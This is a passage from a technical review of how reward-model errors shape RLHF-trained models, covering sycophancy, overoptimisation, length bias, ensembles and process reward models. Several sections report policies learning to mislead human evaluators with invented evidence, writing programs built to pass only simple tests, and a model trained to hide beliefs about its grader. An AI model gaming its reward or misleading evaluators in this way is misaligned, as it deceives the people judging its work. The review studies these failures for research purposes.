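With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 5 percentage points, $B(x)$ would have to exceed 0.56.

Annotators might favour answers that endorse a user's false belief because agreeing seems kinder, or because they hold the same belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having people label answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than using independent annotators.

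The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own conversations. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid moral claim, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the margin was −2 points.

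The contrast fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and answers. Community Alignment also does not rely wholly on other people's prompts. The codebook in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists 62,295 conversations that began with a ready-made prompt and 27,961 that did not. A better test would have each prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pair of answers.

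### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

The theory linking annotators to behaviour assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any response any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Real policies use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Shapira and colleagues tested existing models to see whether the predictions hold outside these ideal conditions.

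They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

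On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this difference a *reward tilt* towards agreement. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. On most prompts the tilt favoured correction, and the theory predicts that optimisation on these prompts will make a policy less sycophantic, at least while the optimisation is weak.

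The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a separate policy. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and decreased on the others, as predicted. This result follows partly from the test's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the researchers had measured the tilt on answers that other models were instructed to write, and it correctly predicted how sycophancy would change in answers that the separate policy wrote without such instructions.

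The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment, and that the two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differ in tone and confidence as well as agreement. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for sounding encouraging. The theorem applies either way, since it concerns correlation, but a developer would need to know which feature to correct.

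The evidence on actual training is thinner. Shapira and colleagues found that one released policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. They did not vary $\beta$ or train policies on rewards with different tilts, so the predicted rise from 20% to 40%, 65% and 83% remains a calculation. The direction of the change can also vary. In earlier tests at Anthropic, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), best-of-N with the company's preference model made a policy less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while reinforcement learning made that behaviour more common.

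### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer who knows about the tilt can try to cancel it. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. For prompts with a false stance, Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the worked example, the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, the same as the extra reward for endorsement. The trained policy endorses the false claim 20% of the time, just as the base policy did, so the correction prevents an increase but doesn't lower the original rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is minimal. Of all the policies that endorse the claim no more often than the base policy, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

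Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false stance. This penalty keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

It is harder to find a detector for $A$ that stays accurate during training. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so applying it correctly requires knowing whether the user is wrong. Otherwise, a developer would penalise agreement with correct statements.

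Even a fairly good detector can fail under optimisation. Suppose it misses 10% of endorsing answers in the worked example, so those answers keep their extra point. At $\beta=3$ the policy endorses the false claim 42% of the time instead of 20%, and at $\beta=5$, 80% of the time. Training moves probability to the endorsements that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input) to detect sycophancy inside a reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N to select feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the original reward, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion as $N$ rose towards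 32, but with the penalised reward it depended less.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a penalty on the sycophancy item of a rubric-based reward narrowed the difference between three models' ratings of the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. The difference also narrowed for types of text that were not in the training data, but some of it remained. These results are encouraging about penalties in general, but it is still unclear whether the minimal version preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

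### When the KL penalty fails

An agreement penalty deals with an error the developer already knows about. For unknown errors, developers rely partly on the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near responses the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

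Their proof constructs a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance that a base policy's response earns more than $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A new policy could give responses with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which raises its average reward by more than 10. The KL divergence is about

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}\approx0.16.$$

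If the policy instead gives responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 cases, the average still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. Responses with even higher rewards, produced rarely enough, can raise the average by any amount with almost no divergence. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 for both policies.

If those enormous rewards are errors, the responses may not be good, and average reward can grow without limit while true quality is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the ideal policy also fails under heavy tails, because $Z(x)$ becomes infinite for every positive $\beta$.

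The theorem proves that such policies exist, but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow very large, in which case quality might improve too. They also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. A search for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards found some, but outputting the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. With over $10^{2000}$ possible strings, the search could not rule out others with even higher rewards.

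A reward can be unsafe to optimise even if its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation can raise true quality without limit if quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. For example, if a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest rewards go mostly to mediocre answers that the model overrates by chance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains overoptimisation in experiments whose rewards appear to be light-tailed.

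In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the reward's tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the altered reward. Under a KL penalty, this reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

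The researchers also tried a penalty based on *Rényi divergence*, which grows faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses much more likely. With this penalty, the training reward and the stronger model's score stayed more closely aligned. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. A policy can then no longer reach enormous average rewards while incurring only a small penalty, but it can still gain an ordinary amount of extra reward by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

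## Experiments that train models against a learned reward

The theory describes the best possible policy for a given reward. It takes experiments to find out how the errors of a real reward model affect a policy trained in the ordinary way. These experiments are expensive because someone has to judge the policy's responses at every stage. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided that expense by running experiments without human judges.

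### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings as the truth. They used this "gold" model to score both responses in 100,000 pairs, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models using PPO or best-of-N. The gold model took little compute to run, so they could check every policy against it as often as they liked.

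As optimisation continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is that last stage, where the learned reward still rises but true quality falls. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the smaller model scored "A sponge" highest, giving it 0.23, while the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the smaller model scored one about a tornado stirring up debris highest, giving it 0.90, while the gold model gave it −0.34.

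Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and measure the gold score from the base policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger $a$ means a faster gain, and a larger $b$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-N curve has slope $a-2bd$, so it peaks at

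$$d=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R=\frac{a^2}{4b},$$

and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. The peak is then a gain of 1 at a KL divergence of 4. For best-of-N the divergence is about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which puts the peak near $N=148$. A better reward model with $b=0.125$ would double the best gain to 2, but at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million responses per prompt.

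The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise in the gold score, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' theorem on light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in that score mainly to responses unlike any in the training data, for which the small model's scores stop tracking the gold scores.

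### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. The coefficient $b$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, and for reinforcement learning the same $a$ fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Going through the same comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

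The policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

With a KL penalty, PPO reached a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

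They also found that PPO reached a higher peak than best-of-N but moved much further from the base policy to get there. The same divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation, so a developer who finds a safe divergence for one method can't assume it is safe for another. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses a covariance formula like that of Shapira and colleagues to estimate the highest reward possible at each divergence. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

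Collecting new labels during training should delay the decline. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows slowly with $k$, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

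### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear scaling law for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of how far the policy moves.

They treat the true reward of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about the rest. The best of $n$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so the data can support only a limited gain, however cleverly a developer uses them. A policy's KL divergence $K$ sets another limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

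$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller quantity, more comparisons don't raise the limit. When the logarithm is smaller, moving further from the base policy doesn't raise it either, and risks overoptimisation. So the divergence that a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

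The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the $N$ at which best-of-N earned the highest gold score for each reward model. In the main test, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. This suggests that collecting more labels would help little, since doubling $M$ from 300,000 to 600,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%.

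The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. In the same test, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The variety of prompts may have mattered as much as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

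### The same decline without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall in quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against human-written ones.

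As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described them well. Under light penalties, policies tended to perform best after only a quarter of the training data and then get worse. The smallest policies declined almost immediately, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting the objective for length didn't eliminate the decline.

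The explanation is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses nobody judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one judgement for A over B and one for B over A. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could give each half the time, or it could nearly always answer C, which nobody judged, and give A and B rarely but equally often. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

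### What a gold model cannot show about people

The experiments with gold models measure how far a learned reward departs from the labels it was trained on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their design can't capture. Their gold model labelled every pair consistently, while human annotators get tired, disagree, and choose answers that only look right.

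The gold model could also be wrong. For the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the policy had improved by the experiment's measure.

So the curves are good evidence about how copying errors grow under optimisation. To see how optimisation affects the errors people make themselves, researchers have to use human preferences or have people judge the trained policy's answers.

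### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how PPO increased the reward in three settings. These were WebGPT, long answers to general questions with human preference labels; Stack, technical questions with preferences taken from user votes; and RLCD, conversations with synthetic preferences. The researchers grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the total gain came from writing longer responses.

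Another experiment used PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, compared the trained policy's responses with the base policy's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
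| Win rate over base policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over base policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, perhaps partly because responses there were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues accept that the simulated annotators may be biased toward long answers, but that bias does not seem to be the whole explanation. When they drew eight responses from the base policy and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although these responses were longer than the ones from length-only training. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so a policy rewarded for length learns to write more descriptively. Even so, a policy trained on a learned reward that does no better than a word count has learned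 little about quality from it.

Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average output length from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. None of the researchers' changes to PPO brought length back to the base policy's level.

### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that human evaluators miss. In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on human judgements of similar arguments. In a second task, the policy wrote programs. The researchers then paid 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge whether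 responses were correct.

Training against the Chatbot Arena reward raised the share of the policy's answers that the evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that the evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with this reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward model. Like the base policy, the trained policies invented evidence, but their inventions were more believable and their arguments more consistent.

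The rate at which evaluators approved wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so in this part of the study they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset instead of using a learned reward. The policy learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. A fixed check that imitates hurried human checking has the same weakness as a reward model trained on that checking.

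Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained policies directly on correctness, accuracy improved and evaluators were misled far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

Evaluators had three minutes per question, too little for most people to read the passage carefully, and ten minutes per program. The study is therefore strong evidence about quick judgements, which many preference datasets contain, but weaker evidence about what careful experts would miss.

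In these experiments the policies found the weaknesses by trial and error. Marks and colleagues instead trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, and then trained it to hide those beliefs, for an auditing experiment at Anthropic in 2025. The model also acted on biases that the researchers had held back for testing. One was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish responses containing a colour word. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the model's word probabilities before and after training and found that colour words stood out on Spanish text. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment shows what a model can do with beliefs about its grader, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

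### Using several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any high score on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-model design with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. They trained an *ensemble* of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

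With best-of-N, both rules prevented any visible decline up to $N=12{,}500$, whereas the plain average still led to overoptimisation. With PPO, the rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Results with real preferences were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on human comparisons for two of their tasks, summaries and helpful dialogue. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they scored the responses that optimisation produced differently. Their scores differed more when the researchers had pretrained the base models separately, from different random seeds. Ensembles of these more varied models also worked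 better. In best-of-N on summaries, the largest ones won 90% of comparisons with the base policy, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. These figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, but some methods need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and got gold scores similar to those of three full models. *Weight averaging* goes further by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averaged six models, the number the method's inventors recommend. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on weight averaging had combined only models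 that shared one pretraining, which vary less than models pretrained separately.

An ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that all its members make, however their scores are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors even when the models had been pretrained separately. When they trained a dialogue policy against an ensemble, the share of its responses written as lists rose to about 50%, although the annotators had shown no obvious preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

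Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a developer averages the rewards of more models, the true quality of the optimal policy approaches what training on their long-run average reward would give, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. That long-run average is the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but if every model overrates lists, a larger ensemble will overrate them more reliably.

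## Experiments with models that score only the outcome

An outcome scoring model is trained on labels from an answer key, so annotators' preferences for long answers or for agreement don't affect them. But the labels don't account for the steps before the final answer, and experiments since 2021 have tested how much that matters.

### Training on the final answer

Cobbe and colleagues took their arithmetic puzzles from GSM8K, a dataset they built with about 7,500 training problems of two to eight steps each. Their outcome scoring model learned from 100 sampled solutions to each problem. It makes a prediction after every token, and the target for every prediction in a solution is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The last prediction serves as the score.

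Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 12 pencils and 20 loose pencils, so 92 in all. Two solutions might go like this:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 × 12 = 62 (wrong) | 6 × 12 = 72 (right) |
| Step 2 | 62 + 20 = 92 (wrong) | 72 + 20 = 82 (wrong) |
| Label | 1 | 0 |

Solution A gets full credit because its two errors cancel. Solution B gets no credit because it contains one error, so its correct multiplication also counts as an example of failure.

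If the trained network gives solution B a score of 0.1, a developer learns that the answer is probably wrong, but can't tell from that score whether the mistake is in the multiplication, the addition or the reading of the question. A fall in the network's predictions from 0.8 to 0.1 during step 2 suggests a mistake there. But each prediction estimates whether the final answer will be correct, so it can also fall at a correct step that leads into difficult algebra.

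Using the scoring model to pick the best of 100 solutions improved results on GSM8K about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the scoring model rated highly. They also found that using a large model to write solutions and a small one to score them worked much better than the reverse. They suspect that the scoring model often relies on coarse rules of thumb rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

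### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a right answer comes with a mistake in the working. One GSM8K problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A policy trained only to reach right answers correctly gave 12, but its working included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

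The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained some versions to imitate full human solutions. They started others from five worked examples, then trained them on whichever of the model's own solutions reached the right answer or scored highest. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scoring model chose one. For each version, people then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with right answers.

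| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Practice, rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome scoring model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process scoring model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Practice, rewarding right answers | Outcome scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
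| Practice, rewarding the outcome scoring model's favourites | Outcome scoring model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of scoring model did about equally well. The last two rows differ more. Training on a network's guess about the answer produced much better reasoning than training on the answer itself. These percentages are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the 19.8% figure, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one found a mistake in 31.7%.

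Uesato and colleagues think that the outcome-scoring model learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. Recognising a sensible step may be easier for a network than working out the answer. Some of the agreement could also arise because the network's prediction at a correct early step can't take account of a later mistake. The researchers caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

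### Scoring every step

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step-level scoring in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Working with MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, they paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in most cases. They used these labels to train a process scoring model based on GPT-4. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and a single step at 0.1 brings the score below 0.1.

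The process scoring model, choosing among many solutions per problem, picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9% when choosing from 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scoring model and 61.3% for majority voting. This wasn't a fair test of the labels, because the outcome scoring model had learned from ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the annotators had mostly seen wrong solutions selected for being convincing.

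Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large process scoring model, instead of human annotators, labelled the same solutions for three groups of small scoring models. One group learned whether each step was correct, another only whether the whole solution was free of mistakes, and the last only whether the final answer matched the key. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, followed by whole-solution labels, which were noticeably better than answer-matching. Step labels therefore seem to help both by withholding credit when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer and by locating the mistake.

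Knowing where a solution went wrong matters more on hard problems. If a thirty-step solution is labeled only "wrong", the error could be in any of thirty steps, compared with four in a four-step solution. Also, if 95% of solutions to a problem fail, learning that another has failed conveys only $\log_2(1/0.95)\approx0.07$ bits of information, compared with one bit when half fail.

This helps explain why the OpenAI and DeepMind results differ. GSM8K solutions are short, so an outcome label narrows down where the mistake is. DeepMind also had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth of OpenAI's number. Lightman and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that a small number of step labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number of outcome labels, as at DeepMind, and that step labels gave better accuracy as their number grew. The two results are therefore consistent. But OpenAI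 measured only final answers and did not train a policy against either kind of score, so its experiment doesn't show which kind is more reliable under optimisation.

### Labelling steps automatically

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed labelling a step by what tends to follow it. A language model, the "completer", takes the solution up to that step and finishes it $N$ times. If $k$ of the completions reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

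$$\text{soft label}=\frac{k}{N},\qquad \text{hard label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=0.\end{cases}$$

Training against the resulting scores with PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training against an outcome scoring model raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

The labels measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong but the completer notices and recovers one time in ten. The chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

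$$1-0.9^{N},$$

or 34% with 4 completions and 57% with 8. Now suppose the step is right but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds one time in ten. With 8 completions, the step gets a hard label of 0 in 43% of cases. More completions reduce the second error and increase the first. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 completions, and accuracy declined with more, apparently because more wrong steps passed.

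The completions also take a lot of computing. Labelling a 16-step solution with 8 completions per step takes 128 completions. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a method called OmegaPRM reduces this number by searching for the first wrong step. It tests the middle of the solution, then continues in whichever half should contain the mistake. For 16 steps, that takes about four tests, or 32 completions.

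Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They tested each scoring model on finding the first mistake in a solution and on choosing the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer. The score for finding mistakes combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

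| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding mistakes (out of 100) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests, although the best-of-8 differences are small and a majority vote got 66.2%. On hard problems, many solutions reach the right answer through flawed steps. A model that detects those flaws gives the solutions lower scores, which reduces its accuracy on a test that counts only answers. In four public process scoring models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that they had become outcome scoring models in practice. Wang and colleagues had found automatic labels better than OpenAI's human ones, probably because they compared the two by final answers.

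Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and an LLM judge placed the first mistake at the same step. A model of the same size trained on this filtered data scored 73.5 at finding mistakes and 67.6% on best-of-8. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to training without step labels. The scoring model writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution, and it is rewarded only for a correct verdict on the outcome. Checking the steps carefully makes a correct verdict more likely, so training can strengthen step checking indirectly. Solutions whose errors cancel out are an exception, because they reach the right answer and a careful checker would be penalised for rejecting them.

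### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a return to simpler rewards. For mathematics, programming and logic, the company used a rule to compare the final answer with the key, or test cases to check the code, instead of a neural scoring model of either kind. It gave a second reward of equal weight to responses that used the required format. Peiyi Wang, who had led the work on automatic step labels as a DeepSeek intern, was a core contributor.

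DeepSeek says it used rules instead of a neural reward model because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model in response would also take a lot of computing and complicate the process. Trained with rules alone, a first version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, over 10,400 training steps.

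DeepSeek's experience is compatible with DeepMind's finding that training on a learned outcome score produced better reasoning than training on the answer key. DeepMind ran at most five rounds of training and, in the experiment that showed the largest benefit, retrained the scoring model after every round. DeepSeek trained for much longer and wanted to avoid that retraining. The experiments on overoptimisation suggest that a learned score can give better results for a short time and still fail under heavier optimisation. However, DeepSeek reports its experience as an observation, not as a controlled comparison of the two rewards.

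### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Answer-matching rules can reject right answers written in unexpected forms, which makes learned verifiers attractive. A rule that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which four common configurations accepted from 54% to 95% of mathematically identical rewrites. Language models that compare an answer with the key are more flexible, but more often err by accepting wrong answers.

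If a verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

$$J=1-a-b.$$

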